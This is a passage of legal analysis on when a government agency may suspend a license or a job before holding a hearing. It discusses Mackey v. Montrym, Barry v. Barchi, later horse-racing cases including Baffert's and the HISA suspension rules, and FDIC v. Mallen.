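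Drivers would probably request hearings if each request automatically postponed the suspension, since a request takes little effort and lets them keep driving longer. It is less likely that many would refuse the test just to gain a few more days of driving. The majority's argument is therefore strong against a prior hearing with witnesses and adjournments, but weak against a short written response with a deadline, which is all the district court had required. That procedure need not have delayed Montrym's suspension, because the Registrar had the report for 13 days before he acted.

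Campbell's best argument was that a driver's response is useful only if the Registrar can postpone a suspension when the driver's story seems convincing. Drivers would then have a reason to invent stories, and officials would be pressured to accept them. That is a real drawback, but a firm deadline would limit what a driver could gain by lying.

### A hearing the notice did not mention

The majority relied on the same-day hearing at nearly every step. Sikora told the Court that if any one feature made the law constitutional, it was this hearing. Stewart called it "largely fictional", partly because the state did not tell drivers about it. The suspension notice mentioned only an appeal to the Board within ten days. The same-day hearing was a registry practice, and Hagopian said he knew of no written regulation describing it. A justice replied that lawyers are bound to know the law, but Hagopian's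 point was that the hearing was a custom. Burger presumed that Montrym had skipped the hearing on his lawyer's advice, while Stewart suspected that Montrym did not know about it.

Even a driver who knew about the hearing could not settle a factual dispute on the day he surrendered his license, because the officer would not be there. The district court majority wrote that hearings were "rarely, if ever, held" that day. Campbell answered that appearing with a lawyer to point out errors is still a hearing, even if witnesses come later. Stewart thought the same-day appearance was little more than a chance to schedule a hearing. He suggested that the state copy its procedure for ordinary traffic tickets, in which a driver who asks for a hearing gets a date and the police are told when to appear.

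It was also unclear how much the hearing officer could decide. Burger wrote that the matter might have ended if Montrym's lawyer had sent the Registrar a copy of the order dismissing the drunk-driving charge. But he conceded in a footnote that the Registrar might lack the power to decide whether that order was binding. Sikora said that hearing officers customarily honored such orders. Hagopian said that the Registrar had received the court record before the suspension and ignored it.

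The majority has the better argument about timing, if its estimates were accurate. Ten days is a small part of a 90-day suspension, and Illinois could take 20 days just to set a hearing date. But the estimates came from the parties, not from records of actual hearings, and the district court majority called the wait for witnesses "unpredictable".

Stewart has the better argument about notice, since a prompt hearing does little for a driver who never learns that he can have one. Burger wrote for the majority that the Court would not decide the issue because Montrym had not raised it in his pleadings.

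The ruling covered only the law as written, and Montrym could still argue in the district court that the state had treated him unconstitutionally. Stewart thought Montrym should win there unless the state had told him about the same-day hearing and guaranteed a quick and final decision. Stewart relied on *Barry v. Barchi*, decided the same day, in which the Court ruled for a horse trainer because New York had not assured him a prompt hearing after it suspended his license.

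## Barry v. Barchi (1979): a horse trainer whose hearing could come too late

John Barchi trained harness horses in New York. Unlike Massachusetts, New York did not guarantee a same-day hearing or anything close to it, and its law allowed a trainer to serve his whole suspension before racing officials had proved anything against him.

### A drugged horse and no culprit

On June 22, 1976, Be Alert, a horse that Barchi trained, finished second at Monticello Raceway. The horse had passed a blood test before the race, but a urine test afterward showed traces of Lasix, a diuretic that may improve a horse's performance. New York banned giving a horse drugs within 48 hours of a race. On June 24 the track steward, who enforced the rules for the state's Racing and Wagering Board, told Barchi about the result, and Barchi said he was innocent.

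At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barry v. Barchi* (1978), his lawyer, Joseph Faraldo, described the next two weeks. Barchi passed a private lie-detector test on about June 29 and another at the Board's request the next day. The examiners asked whether he had given the horse Lasix, had told anyone else to, or knew how it got there. The Board investigated but never found out who was responsible. On July 8 the steward suspended Barchi's license for 15 days, starting July 10. The state's lawyer, Robert Hammer, confirmed that this was the entire punishment.

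Barchi went to federal court without asking the Board for a hearing. He argued that New York had to give him a hearing before suspending him and that it had no rational basis for presuming he was at fault. A three-judge district court upheld the presumption but struck down the suspension procedure, and the state appealed.

### The presumption of fault

The steward's only evidence that Barchi had drugged Be Alert or been careless was the drug itself. The steward relied on a presumption, which lets an official treat one fact as proof of another until someone offers evidence against it. Under the Board's rules, if a test after the race found any amount of a drug, officials presumed that the trainer had given it to the horse or had negligently failed to stop someone else from doing so. The rules also required trainers to guard each horse well enough to keep outsiders from drugging it.

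In theory, a trainer could rebut the presumption. Hammer called it "a rule of evidence, nothing more" and agreed that it would not count against a trainer if the owner had secretly drugged the horse. Faraldo said that in practice the Board held trainers liable regardless. When a justice asked about a trainer who had spent the previous three days in the hospital, Faraldo replied that the Board would suspend him anyway. Hammer said the stewards had discretion, but the record did not show why they had suspended Barchi after he passed both tests.

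The lie-detector tests suggested that Barchi had not drugged the horse, but they helped him less against the charge of negligence. A trainer may know nothing about a drugging because he left the stable unguarded. To answer that charge, Barchi would have had to show how he guarded Be Alert or who got past him, and he may have had no way to find out who did.

Some states were stricter. West Virginia made the trainer the "absolute insurer" of a horse's condition, whatever anyone else did to it. In *Hubel v. West Virginia Racing Commission*, Judge Winter (1975) wrote for a federal appeals court that this strict liability, combined with immediate suspension, deterred tampering. Illinois courts had struck down a similar rule in 1969. The Supreme Court did not have to choose between these positions, because Barchi had not appealed the ruling that upheld New York's milder version. Justice Byron White,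 writing for the majority, accepted the inference of Barchi's negligence as "defensible".

The presumption makes sense as a way to get trainers to guard their horses, since they are best placed to do so. It is much weaker as evidence that a particular trainer was careless. Courts had convicted Love, but in Barchi's case one laboratory result established both the violation and his fault, so he needed the later hearing much more than Love did.

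### Probable cause before the hearing

White, writing for five justices, held that New York could suspend a trainer before hearing both sides' witnesses and deciding whom to believe, if it had probable cause to believe that someone had drugged the horse and that the trainer had at least been negligent. A report from the Board's testing official was enough evidence at this stage that someone had drugged Be Alert, although it was "untested and not beyond error", and the presumption was enough evidence of negligence.

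A laboratory has less reason than Montrym's arresting officer to distort its account, but it can make mistakes that nobody will notice without a second test. Faraldo told the justices that he had never seen the sample or the analysis and still did not know whether Be Alert had Lasix in its system. He conceded that he had not asked for the evidence.

White pointed out that Barchi learned about the test immediately and had more than one chance to give the investigators his side before New York suspended him 16 days later. The probable cause rule therefore comes from a case in which the license holder had notice and an informal opportunity to respond. A lower court would have to extend the ruling to cover an agency that gave neither.

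White did not cite *Mathews* but weighed similar interests. He called the trainer's interest substantial and the state's interest in honest racing important, and thought the state's interest was "most acute" once it had probable cause. Hammer had argued that harness racing needed unusually strict control. He said New York legalized betting on it in 1940, and within 15 years criminals had moved in, bringing kickbacks and several killings. The state adopted its suspension procedure in 1954 after an inquiry that followed the murder of a union official. White used this history to reject Barchi's separate complaint that New York forbade stays for harness trainers but not for thoroughbred trainers.

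The history explains why New York regulated the sport strictly, but it does not show that Barchi had to be suspended before a hearing. The track had already paid the winning bets on the June 22 race and could not reverse the payments. A suspension could protect only people who bet on later races, and Winter had justified West Virginia's rule on that ground. White did not ask how likely a trainer who had passed two lie-detector tests was to race another drugged horse.

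### A 15-day penalty and a 30-day decision

Section 8022 of New York's Unconsolidated Laws set out the hearing procedure. A suspended trainer had ten days after notice to demand a hearing. The Board then had to give him "prompt notice" of a time and place, but the statute set no deadline for the hearing, and the Board could adjourn it. Once the hearing ended, the Board had 30 days to issue its decision. Until then, the suspension remained "in full force and effect".

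Hammer said the Board moved faster than this in practice. It had offered another trainer, Daigneault, a hearing within two days, and had also suspended him for 15 days. The table applies that pace to Barchi, assuming he received notice on July 8.

| Step | Barchi demands a hearing at once | Barchi takes the full ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Steward orders the suspension | July 8 | July 8 |
| Barchi demands a hearing | July 8 | July 18 |
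| Suspension begins | July 10 | July 10 |
| Board holds the hearing | July 10 | July 20 |
| Suspension ends | July 24 | July 24 |
| Last day for the Board's decision | August 9 | August 19 |

Even if the Board had held a hearing on the first day of the suspension, it could lawfully have waited until August 9 to decide, 16 days after the suspension ended. A ruling for Barchi at that point could have cleared his name, but he would still have missed the races. If the Board had taken a month to schedule the hearing, he would have served the whole suspension before he could present his case. White thought it "as likely as not" that this would happen to trainers with short suspensions.

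The same deadlines would have mattered much less if the Board had suspended Barchi for a year. The shorter the penalty, the sooner the agency has to hear the case, because a decision that takes a month is useless to someone suspended for two weeks. This is awkward for agencies, which might reasonably expect a small penalty to require less procedure.

A stay would also have solved the problem. Hammer claimed that the Board sometimes granted stays even though the statute said suspensions remained in force. One justice asked whether that meant he had "discretionary authority to ignore a statute". Faraldo said he had never seen the Board grant a stay, and that it had refused one to Daigneault. The district court had concluded that the statute did not allow stays, and the Supreme Court saw no error in that reading. It also held that Barchi did not have to use the Board's procedure before suing,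 because he was challenging the adequacy of that procedure.

### Why the state gains nothing by waiting

Delay before a suspension can hurt the public, because a trainer who may be drugging horses is still racing them. Once the state has suspended him, the public is protected, and further delay only keeps a possibly innocent person out of work. White concluded that the trainer's interest in a quick resolution then becomes "paramount". He saw "little or no state interest" in an appreciable delay, and New York had not suggested any. If anything, he thought, the state should want to know early whether the trainer was honest.

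New York could have made a better argument, that an agency may need time to retest a sample, find witnesses or prepare a careful decision. The Court later accepted a longer delay in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), partly because a bank regulator needed time to deliberate. But these reasons justify only the time an agency actually needs, and section 8022 set no limit on the wait for a hearing. The Court did not specify a number of days, but it required a hearing that would "proceed and be concluded without appreciable delay", so an agency cannot comply by opening a hearing promptly and then taking weeks to decide.

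Winter's court had upheld West Virginia's procedure in 1975. On May 23, 1973, stewards suspended Richard Hubel, who owned and trained horses, for 47 days ending on June 30. On June 6, he asked for a hearing. The rules required the racing commission to schedule it between 10 and 30 days later, which could have been as late as July 6. The suspension ended before the federal court heard his case. Hubel challenged only the lack of a stay, not the commission's speed, and he lost. After *Barchi*, a trainer in his position could argue that the hearing date itself violated due process.

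### Clients who do not come back

Brennan, joined by Stewart, Marshall and Stevens, agreed that the lack of a prompt hearing made Barchi's suspension unconstitutional. He declined to decide whether Barchi should also have had a hearing beforehand, though he doubted that New York's reasons were strong enough to justify postponing it.

He paid more attention than White to what a trainer loses. Trainers earn much of their income from race winnings, and an owner who keeps a suspended trainer cannot race his horses. The owner immediately moves them to another trainer and often leaves them there to spare them another change. Barchi submitted an affidavit from a trainer who had lost business this way during one suspension and suffered lasting damage from another that officials later reversed. New York did not dispute that such losses could be permanent even if the suspension was a mistake.

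Faraldo said that harness horses raced about once a week, so a 15-day suspension meant an owner lost two weeks of racing. Asked whether ten days would be acceptable, he said it would do nearly as much harm.

Brennan gives "prompt" a stricter meaning than White does. White was most concerned that a trainer might serve the full penalty before the state had to prove its case, so under his opinion a decision on the tenth day of a 15-day suspension might be soon enough. Brennan would require the hearing "either before or immediately after suspension", while the trainer could still avoid lasting harm. By the tenth day, Barchi's clients could already have left. Brennan's test accounts for that loss better, but it is harder to apply because an agency has to know how the license holder's business works. White's opinion binds lower courts, though it also recognized that even a temporary suspension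 can have severe consequences.

### Sixteen days without an emergency

Barchi learned about the test on June 24, and his suspension began 16 days later, on July 10. White thought the gap helped the state's case because it gave Barchi time to respond. Brennan thought it made the state's need for speed less believable, because an agency that thinks a positive test requires immediate action does not usually wait more than two weeks. He thought the same of the Board's claimed practice of granting stays.

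Waiting can make a procedure fairer and also show that the agency had time for a hearing. New York could say that it spent the time investigating, but the investigation was inconclusive, and the steward finally relied on the test result and the presumption, which he already had on June 24. Faraldo pointed out that New York already had a full hearing procedure, so holding the hearing before the suspension would have required nothing extra.

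If courts applied Brennan's argument mechanically, it could give agencies a reason to suspend licenses at once and investigate later, since judges would hold any delay against them. That would have been worse for Barchi, who kept his license during the investigation. A court can avoid this by asking what the agency did during the delay and whether it learned anything it needed before it could act.

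### New York's emergency finding

Section 401(3) of New York's State Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect on September 1, 1976, about two months after Barchi's suspension, gave license holders another protection. It allowed an agency to suspend a license summarily if it found that public health, safety or welfare "imperatively requires emergency action" and included that finding in its order. The agency then had to begin and decide the case promptly. White quoted the section in footnote 13 but held that it had no bearing on suspensions that came before it.

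Section 401(3) required more of an agency than the Constitution did. Under White's opinion, New York needed only probable cause to think that a trainer had broken the rules, but the statute also required it to explain why the public could not wait for a hearing. In *Gerard v. Barry* (1977), a state appeals court nullified the summary suspension of a racetrack veterinarian because the Board had made no emergency finding. Hammer told the justices that the case involved a scheme to switch horses and that the veterinarian later went to prison for a year.

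The lawyers disagreed about what the section would have meant for Barchi. Faraldo thought the Board would have had to hold a full hearing before suspending him unless it found an emergency. Hammer thought a drugged horse would automatically justify a summary suspension, and he questioned whether the section applied to cases like Barchi's. Hammer's reading would make the finding a formality in every doping case, which is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires an agency to find an emergency. The Board had also just waited 16 days, so it would have struggled to explain what the emergency was.

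### Gamble and Baffert

A state that offers a quick hearing usually wins under *Barchi*. In *Gamble v. Webb* (1986), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld Louisiana's suspension of Jack Gamble, a lawyer who owned racehorses. Gamble had said on his license application that he had never been arrested, but police records showed a 1972 arrest for driving while intoxicated. When officials told him about the problem, he replied with a letter that reworded the question so that he could answer "no". The stewards suspended him from May 10, 1983, until he appeared before them. He learned of the suspension on May 15 and asked for a hearing, which was scheduled for May 18.

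Gamble missed that hearing because it was at the racetrack, which the suspension barred him from entering, and his letter did not expressly say that he could come in. The stewards offered to wait for him, but his lawyer refused. He skipped a second date because he had an appeal pending, and a third because he was due to introduce the speaker at a Rotary Club meeting. The court relied on how soon the first hearing was scheduled, how reliable police records are, and the fact that officials had already heard his side. The suspension also had no fixed length, so Gamble could not have served it in full before the hearing.

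Bob Baffert's case had the opposite result. His horse Medina Spirit finished first in the Kentucky Derby on May 1, 2021, and then tested positive for betamethasone, an anti-inflammatory that can mask an injury. On May 17 the New York Racing Association (NYRA), which runs the state's three main thoroughbred tracks, barred him from racing at all of them. It gave him no warning but allowed him seven business days afterward to submit information or arguments. He submitted nothing. On July 14 a federal judge ordered NYRA to stop enforcing the suspension while Baffert's lawsuit continued (*Baffert v. New York Racing Association*, Amon 2021). She found that NYRA, although a private nonprofit, was so closely tied to the state that it had to provide due process.

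Amon concluded that Baffert should have had a hearing before the suspension. Barchi had known about the investigation and had spoken to the investigators, while Baffert learned of his suspension from the letter imposing it. New York's highest court had distinguished *Barchi* similarly in 1983, in the case of a jockey whom NYRA excluded after a limited investigation. NYRA had also based Baffert's suspension on four drug violations in other states and on unspecified "other related information". A hearing could have helped NYRA evaluate the violations. In Arkansas, for example, officials had dropped a planned suspension and imposed only a fine after evidence emerged of possible laboratory errors and contamination.

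She also cited *Barchi* for the idea that a hearing is needed when someone's credibility is at issue, because NYRA thought Baffert had given the press inconsistent explanations. That stretches the case, since on the page she cited, White said that a state need not postpone a suspension to resolve questions of credibility. Her point about the lack of any warning is much stronger.

The timing of the hearing after the suspension was easier to decide. Nearly 60 days had passed without one, and NYRA's lawyer said it would settle the length of the suspension by August 11 and offer a hearing after that. Amon held that a hearing on that schedule could not be prompt. NYRA replied that Baffert should have asked for a hearing, but she thought his lawsuit had made clear that he wanted one.

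Her findings about harm resemble Brennan's. One prominent owner had already moved its horses to other trainers, and five more had said they might. The summer races at Saratoga began the day after her order, and some were open only to horses of a particular age, so a horse that missed those races in 2021 could never run in them.

NYRA's lawyer said it had to act quickly because the Belmont Stakes, scheduled for June 5, was "coming like a freight train". Amon pointed out that Medina Spirit had run in the Preakness without incident two days before the suspension, and that NYRA let trainers with comparable or worse drug records keep racing. The Belmont might explain why NYRA acted in May, but not why Baffert was still waiting for a hearing in July. Her ruling was preliminary, so she decided only that he was likely to win on his due process claim.

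### Provisional suspensions under federal rules

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA), overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, now sets national drug rules for horse racing, and its Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit (HIWU) enforces them. When the rules took effect in May 2023, a positive test for a banned substance at a single laboratory led to automatic suspension, which the Daily Racing Form called a significant change from decades of state practice. HISA (2023) explained that the rule came from the World Anti-Doping Code and was meant as a precaution, not an early finding of guilt. That July, HIWU dismissed a trainer's case after a test of the second sample failed to confirm the first result.

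White had accepted the possibility of this kind of error in *Barchi*, but HISA decided to check for it before the suspension. Under HISA's *What Are Your Options if Your Horse Tests Positive* (2023), a trainer who asked for a test of the second sample could keep racing until the result came back. He paid $2,000, which HISA refunded if the second test did not confirm the first. Finley, in the Thoroughbred Daily News, noted an exception for trainers with more than one horse positive for the same banned substance within six months. A second test is a better remedy for laboratory error than an early hearing with witnesses, but it does not help a trainer who accepts the result and denies fault.

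HISA told the Thoroughbred Daily News that a hearing on whether to lift a trainer's suspension could take place as soon as 48 hours after the trainer requested it. The trainer could also ask for a final hearing as soon as possible. When HISA suspended two Maryland veterinarians, The Racing Biz's *Two Maryland vets hit with HISA provisional suspensions* reported that their hearings would probably take place within several weeks. A veterinarian who waits that long may lose clients, even if the final penalty would have lasted much longer. Under *Barchi*, the question is what the rules assure, and rules that allow a hearing within two days assure less than rules that require one that soon.

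On November 4, 2024, HISA (2024) asked HIWU to limit provisional suspensions to cases in which more than one horse tested positive for the same banned substance, a search of the barn found the substance, or the alleged violation posed a substantial risk to racing or to horses. It lifted all other provisional suspensions that day, though the cases continued. Six people returned to racing, according to the Daily Racing Form. In late 2025 HISA proposed permanent rules, subject to the Federal Trade Commission's approval, that would require immediate suspension only in limited circumstances, such as when a sample contained more than one banned substance. The rules would also let HISA suspend someone whenever it considered this "in the best interest of racing", which is far looser than New York's emergency standard.

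Trainers with several positive tests remain the clearest candidates for summary suspension. The Daily Racing Form's *'Fair Hill Five' trainer Quiroz issued provisional suspension* reports that HISA provisionally suspended Angel Quiroz on September 1, 2026, after three of his horses tested positive for albuterol, a drug that opens the airways. Officials took the samples between July 10 and August 13, according to iDNES.cz's *Sázkařská kauza Fair Hill Five*. The suspension began 19 days after the last sample, but some of that time went to laboratory work, so the delay is weaker evidence against urgency than New York's 16-day wait after it had the test result in Barchi's case. Quiroz's lawyer disputes HISA's claims, and Quiroz plans to contest the suspension.

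## FDIC v. Mallen (1988): an indicted bank president

James Mallen was president of the Farmers State Bank in Kanawha, Iowa. In January 1987 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises some of the banks it insures, suspended him because a grand jury had charged him with lying to the agency. If he asked for a hearing, the FDIC could take up to 90 days to hold it and decide whether he could return. In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen et al* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously accepted this wait, though it was far longer than the 15-day suspension in *Barchi*.

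The order barred Mallen from helping to run any FDIC-insured bank, much as a license suspension would have, although a bank presidency is not a license. Nobody disputed that his position was property.

### A power to suspend with no hearing at all

Congress created the power to suspend indicted bankers in 1966. A Senate committee had concluded that regulators' existing remedies were often either too slow to prevent harm or too severe, such as taking over a bank or ending its deposit insurance. The new provision, section 1818(g) of the federal banking laws, let an agency suspend any bank director or officer charged with a felony involving dishonesty or breach of trust. The suspension lasted until the criminal case was over or the agency lifted it. The director or officer had no right to a hearing before or after being suspended.

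Bernard Feinberg had been president of the Jefferson State Bank in Chicago for 14 years when a federal grand jury indicted him in May 1973 for conspiracy to commit mail fraud. In December he asked the FDIC for a hearing, and the agency replied that one would serve no useful purpose. It suspended him on February 8, 1974, nine months after the indictment. The order also barred him from taking any part in the bank's affairs, so he could not vote his 28 percent of its stock. When he sued, the FDIC argued that the indictment had settled the only relevant question, whether there was probable cause, and that he could contest the charge at his criminal trial.

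Writing for a panel of three federal judges in *Feinberg v. Federal Deposit Ins. Corp*, Richey (1976) agreed that the suspension could come before a hearing, because delay might damage public confidence in banks. But he thought the FDIC had misidentified the question. The statute allowed but did not require the agency to suspend an indicted officer, and gave no guidance on how to choose. The FDIC used this discretion after Feinberg's suspension, when it heard from another banker accused of misapplying bank funds and decided not to suspend him because the practice was common in the industry. Feinberg had no chance to make a similar argument, and a criminal trial would not have covered it.

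The panel required an "immediate post-suspension hearing" with advance notice, a lawyer, written submissions, oral argument and a statement of reasons. It expected the burden to be small because the FDIC had suspended only nine indicted officials in 1974 and 1975, and another 25 had stepped aside voluntarily. Richey suggested that if suspension had followed automatically from an indictment, the officer might not have needed a hearing. This resembles the reasoning in *Love*, where a fixed rule left the driver with nothing to argue about.

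In 1978 Congress kept the agencies' discretion over suspension instead of making it automatic, and it added a standard. An agency could suspend an indicted officer if his continued service "may pose a threat" to depositors or "may threaten to impair public confidence in the bank". The officer had 30 days to request a hearing, and the agency had to hold it within 30 days of his request and decide within another 60. At the hearing, he had to show that he was not a threat. Congress had adopted most of the procedure that the *Feinberg* panel wanted, but a decision that could come 90 days after the request is hard to describe as immediate.

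### From indictment to injunction

Mallen had run the Kanawha bank since 1976 and was the largest shareholder in the company that owned 92 percent of it. In the fall of 1986 the FDIC held a two-week hearing under a different part of the statute on whether to suspend him for misconduct, but the judge withdrew without deciding the case. On December 10 a federal grand jury indicted Mallen on two felony counts. The indictment charged that in 1982 he had left two business interests off a financial statement and failed to disclose several loans on an FDIC questionnaire.

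The FDIC issued an *ex parte* suspension order on January 20, 1987, and served it on January 26, almost seven weeks after the indictment. The order repeated the statutory standard and gave no reasons for thinking Mallen met it. On January 30 his lawyer requested an immediate hearing with witnesses, to begin by February 9. The FDIC's regional counsel first wanted a date no earlier than February 25 and thought live testimony unnecessary. The agency then scheduled the hearing for February 18, which was 19 days after the request.

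Mallen sued on February 6. On February 17, the day before the hearing, Chief Judge Donald O'Brien declared the suspension void in *Mallen v. Federal Deposit Insurance* (1987) and ordered the FDIC not to enforce it. He objected that the statute guaranteed neither a prompt decision nor a chance to present live witnesses. The FDIC then offered a new hearing on March 9. O'Brien thought the offer came too late, because Mallen needed the time to prepare for his criminal trial, which was due to begin on March 16.

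The suspension had lasted 22 days. A jury then convicted Mallen, and on May 29 the trial judge barred him from working at the bank under a separate law on convicted bankers. Before the Supreme Court heard the case, Iowa closed the bank as insolvent, and another bank took over its deposits. The suspension barely mattered by then, but the justices still had to rule on it, and they did so mostly by considering how long it could have lasted.

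### Why the FDIC could act first

O'Brien had rejected the argument that Mallen should have had a hearing before his suspension, and Mallen did not renew it in the Supreme Court. The Court nevertheless explained when an agency may suspend someone before a hearing. Justice Stevens wrote that in "limited cases demanding prompt action", an important government interest can justify postponing the hearing if the agency also has "substantial assurance that the deprivation is not baseless or unwarranted". Read literally, this is stricter than the *Mathews* test because it requires both a strong interest and good evidence, whereas under *Mathews* a very strong interest might outweigh weak evidence.

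The government's interest was in protecting depositors and public confidence in banks. Congress had concluded that this might require suspending indicted bankers quickly, and Stevens considered the interest at least as important as keeping horse racing honest. The assurance came from the grand jury, a group of citizens who hear a prosecutor's evidence and decide whether it justifies a charge. Although they hear only one side, their finding of probable cause is enough to arrest someone. Stevens thought that, together with Congress's judgment about banks, it was also enough to suspend someone from a job.

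The FDIC was Mallen's alleged victim, so it mattered that a grand jury, outside the agency, had examined the accusation. Montrym lost his license on the word of the officer who arrested him, and Barchi lost his because the racing authorities relied on their own laboratory and their own presumption. A grand jury's indictment is a better check than either of these, though weaker than the convictions in *Love*.

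Still, the grand jury had decided that Mallen probably lied in 1982, not that he endangered the bank in 1987. O'Brien made this point when the FDIC compared its procedure to a rule that suspended government contractors merely because a grand jury had indicted them for fraud. Section 1818(g) also required a finding about the bank, and the FDIC had supported that finding only by repeating the statute.

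Stevens's best answer was that an indictment is "an objective fact" that usually makes the public worry about how a bank is run. Depositors may withdraw their money because of a charge that later turns out to be false. At oral argument, the FDIC's lawyer, John Harrison, similarly said that the indictment itself created the danger.

This is a good argument for a law meant to preserve confidence, but it does not apply easily to other suspensions. In horse racing, for example, the harm comes from the drugging itself, and a false accusation against a trainer does not make the next race less honest. An agency that suspends people for what they did, or for the danger they pose, still needs reliable evidence of that conduct or danger.

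Mallen's lawyer, Mary Curtin, said the public in Kanawha was not worried. The indictment had drawn publicity well beyond Iowa, but depositors had not withdrawn their money and the town supported Mallen. O'Brien thought that suspending the longtime president of a small bank might sometimes harm confidence more than letting him stay. That seems plausible in a town where most customers would have known the president, and Mallen could have made this argument to the FDIC in a short written response before the suspension.

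The FDIC had time to hear from Mallen before suspending him. O'Brien wrote that the suspension "cannot be termed swift", though he accepted that such cases generally call for quick action. Stevens gave the dates but did not discuss the gap between the indictment and the order. Because Mallen did not press the issue before the justices, the case is poor authority for letting an agency wait seven weeks and then claim it had no time for a hearing.

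### Three questions about delay

*Barchi* had required a prompt hearing without saying how courts should measure promptness. In *Mallen* the U.S. Supreme Court told them to consider the importance of the private interest and the harm the delay does to it, the government's reason for the delay and how that reason relates to its purpose in suspending, and the likelihood that the interim decision was a mistake. Stevens adapted these factors partly from *Mathews*, which courts use to decide whether more procedure would be worth having. The *Mallen* factors apply when a hearing is already coming, and courts use them to decide whether the agency has a good reason to delay it.

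The table gives the schedules the lawyers argued about, counted from Mallen's request on January 30. His trial was due to start on March 16 and last about a week.

| Schedule | Hearing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait under the statute | March 1 | April 30 |
| Hearing the FDIC set before the lawsuit | February 18 | By April 19 |
| FDIC's offer after losing in the district court | March 9 | Oral by March 26, written by April 8 |

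The FDIC's regulations allowed five days beyond the statute's limit to keep the record open after the hearing. Because the 90 days ran from the request for a hearing, an officer who took the full 30 days to ask could wait 120 days from his suspension for a decision.

#### What Mallen lost by waiting

Stevens called Mallen's interest in his job important and said the government should not interrupt it without substantial justification. But he thought the suspension would add little to the damage the indictment had already done to Mallen's reputation. This argument is persuasive about reputation, but that was only part of the loss. Mallen supervised the bank's staff, was one of its three loan officers, and controlled it through the holding company. Richey had considered a similar loss of control permanent, since nobody could later compensate Feinberg for the votes he could not cast.

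Loss of pay may have been less of a problem. Harrison said nothing in the statute stopped a bank from paying a suspended officer, and he believed Mallen's bank had paid him until it closed. One justice doubted that shareholders would put up with this for long. Stevens did not rely on the pay, so the Court's acceptance of the 90 days does not seem to depend on it.

#### The FDIC's reasons

Stevens wrote that the interest that justified suspending Mallen before a hearing also justified taking care before letting him back. If the FDIC returned a dangerous banker after a hasty hearing, depositors would be no safer than if it had never suspended him. Harrison explained that in the first 30 days the agency had to investigate, find a hearing officer and schedule witnesses, who were usually bank examiners. In the next 60 days the hearing officer would draft a decision for several parts of the FDIC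 to review.

That explains why the FDIC might need some time, but not why it would need 90 days. As in *Barchi*, the public is equally safe whether the agency takes two weeks or three months to decide, as long as the suspension lasts until then. Unlike New York, the FDIC gave reasons for the delay, but its offer to decide Mallen's case within 30 days of a hearing undercut its estimate. O'Brien pointed out that in an earlier case under section 1818(g), the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, had offered a hearing within three to five working days and an oral decision 15 days after it.

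Stevens quoted *Feinberg* on the "complex legal question" and the "subtle interrelation of fact and policy" in such hearings to show that these decisions could be difficult. The *Feinberg* panel had used those words to explain why bankers needed lawyers, and it had still insisted on an immediate hearing. The complex legal question was whether the crime charged involved dishonesty, and Stevens wrote that Mallen's charges "unquestionably" did. The argument would have been stronger for a banker charged with an obscure state offense.

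Stevens added that a suspended officer benefits when the agency avoids "excessive haste". Because the statute made it easy to continue a suspension, an agency in doubt would probably leave it in place. An officer with a complicated case might well prefer that the agency take longer to study it. But the statute already let him postpone the hearing, and Mallen had gone to court to avoid delay, so it is odd to count the extra time as a benefit to him.

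#### The chance of a mistake

Stevens gave this question the most weight. An independent body had found probable cause, the indictment was likely to cause public concern whether or not Mallen was guilty, and the standard for suspension was loose. The Senate had expected suspensions to be "virtually routine", and Stevens thought decisions not to suspend would be rare. He concluded that few suspensions would be mistakes.

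Harrison said he believed that the FDIC had not lifted such a suspension since the 1978 amendments. That could mean the FDIC had suspended the right people, or that an officer had almost no way to prove that an indictment would not worry the public. When a statute requires only that someone "may" threaten confidence, an agency will seldom be wrong, and a hearing will seldom help. The low risk of error in *Mallen* comes as much from how Congress wrote the standard as from the quality of the evidence.

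The Court ruled narrowly on the 90-day delay. Stevens wrote that the period is "not so long that it will always violate due process" and that it would be justified in many cases, "perhaps most". An officer could still argue that the FDIC had no good reason to take so long in his own case, but Mallen could not, because his lawsuit had stopped the process before anyone knew how long it would take.

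### A criminal trial as a second forum

The Speedy Trial Act normally requires a federal trial to start within 70 days of the indictment or the defendant's first court appearance, whichever is later, though many kinds of delay do not count. O'Brien reasoned that the FDIC could therefore always hold back its decision until the trial ended. An acquittal would end the suspension, and a conviction would keep Mallen out of banking under the other law, so the FDIC's ruling would be pointless either way. He called the hearing "a toothless remedy". Curtin told the justices that bankers had to choose between their right to a speedy trial and their right to a hearing.

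Stevens found the trial date "quite irrelevant". Justice Antonin Scalia had made much the same point to Curtin, saying that if Congress thought 90 days was the longest anyone should have to wait, a trial that finished earlier only shortened the wait. They were right about the length of the delay, since sixty days out of work is no worse for a banker when a jury ends it than when the FDIC does.

But Stevens went further and called the trial "an additional forum at which to demonstrate that the suspension was unjustified". The jury would decide whether Mallen had lied, while the FDIC would decide whether the bank was safe with an indicted president. Harrison told the justices that the likelihood of guilt had nothing to do with the FDIC's decision. By the FDIC's own account, an innocent officer could threaten confidence, so an acquittal would not show that suspending him was a mistake. *Feinberg*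 had for this reason rejected the criminal trial as a substitute, and Stevens did not respond to that part of the decision.

The FDIC hearing was the only place where Mallen could argue that he should keep running the bank while he waited for trial, and that argument could help him only if he won it before the verdict. If the FDIC had held the February 18 hearing and decided within the 30 days it later promised, he would have had an answer by March 20, during the week of his trial. A win would then have given him a few days at most back at the bank before the verdict.

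### Whether Barchi was different

O'Brien thought *Barchi* settled the case. He relied partly on Justice Brennan's separate opinion, which required a hearing while the license holder could still avoid lasting harm. Stevens had joined that opinion in 1979. Nine years later he wrote for the Court in *Mallen*, and Brennan and Marshall agreed with him that *Barchi* did not control.

Stevens distinguished the two cases on the ground that New York could finish punishing a trainer before it had to prove anything, while a banker would get either an FDIC decision or a verdict that could end his suspension. Harrison described Barchi's suspension as a penalty that ended automatically after 15 days, and Mallen's as a precaution that would last as long as the criminal case.

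This works for a banker whose case drags on, as Mallen's did. His appeal was still pending more than a year after the suspension, and a ruling in his favor on the ninetieth day would have helped him had he not been convicted in the meantime. It works less well for a banker acquitted on the eightieth day, who, like Barchi, would have served the whole suspension before the agency decided whether he deserved it. Stevens answered that the acquittal would show that "due process has prevailed", which again treats the trial as a hearing about the suspension.

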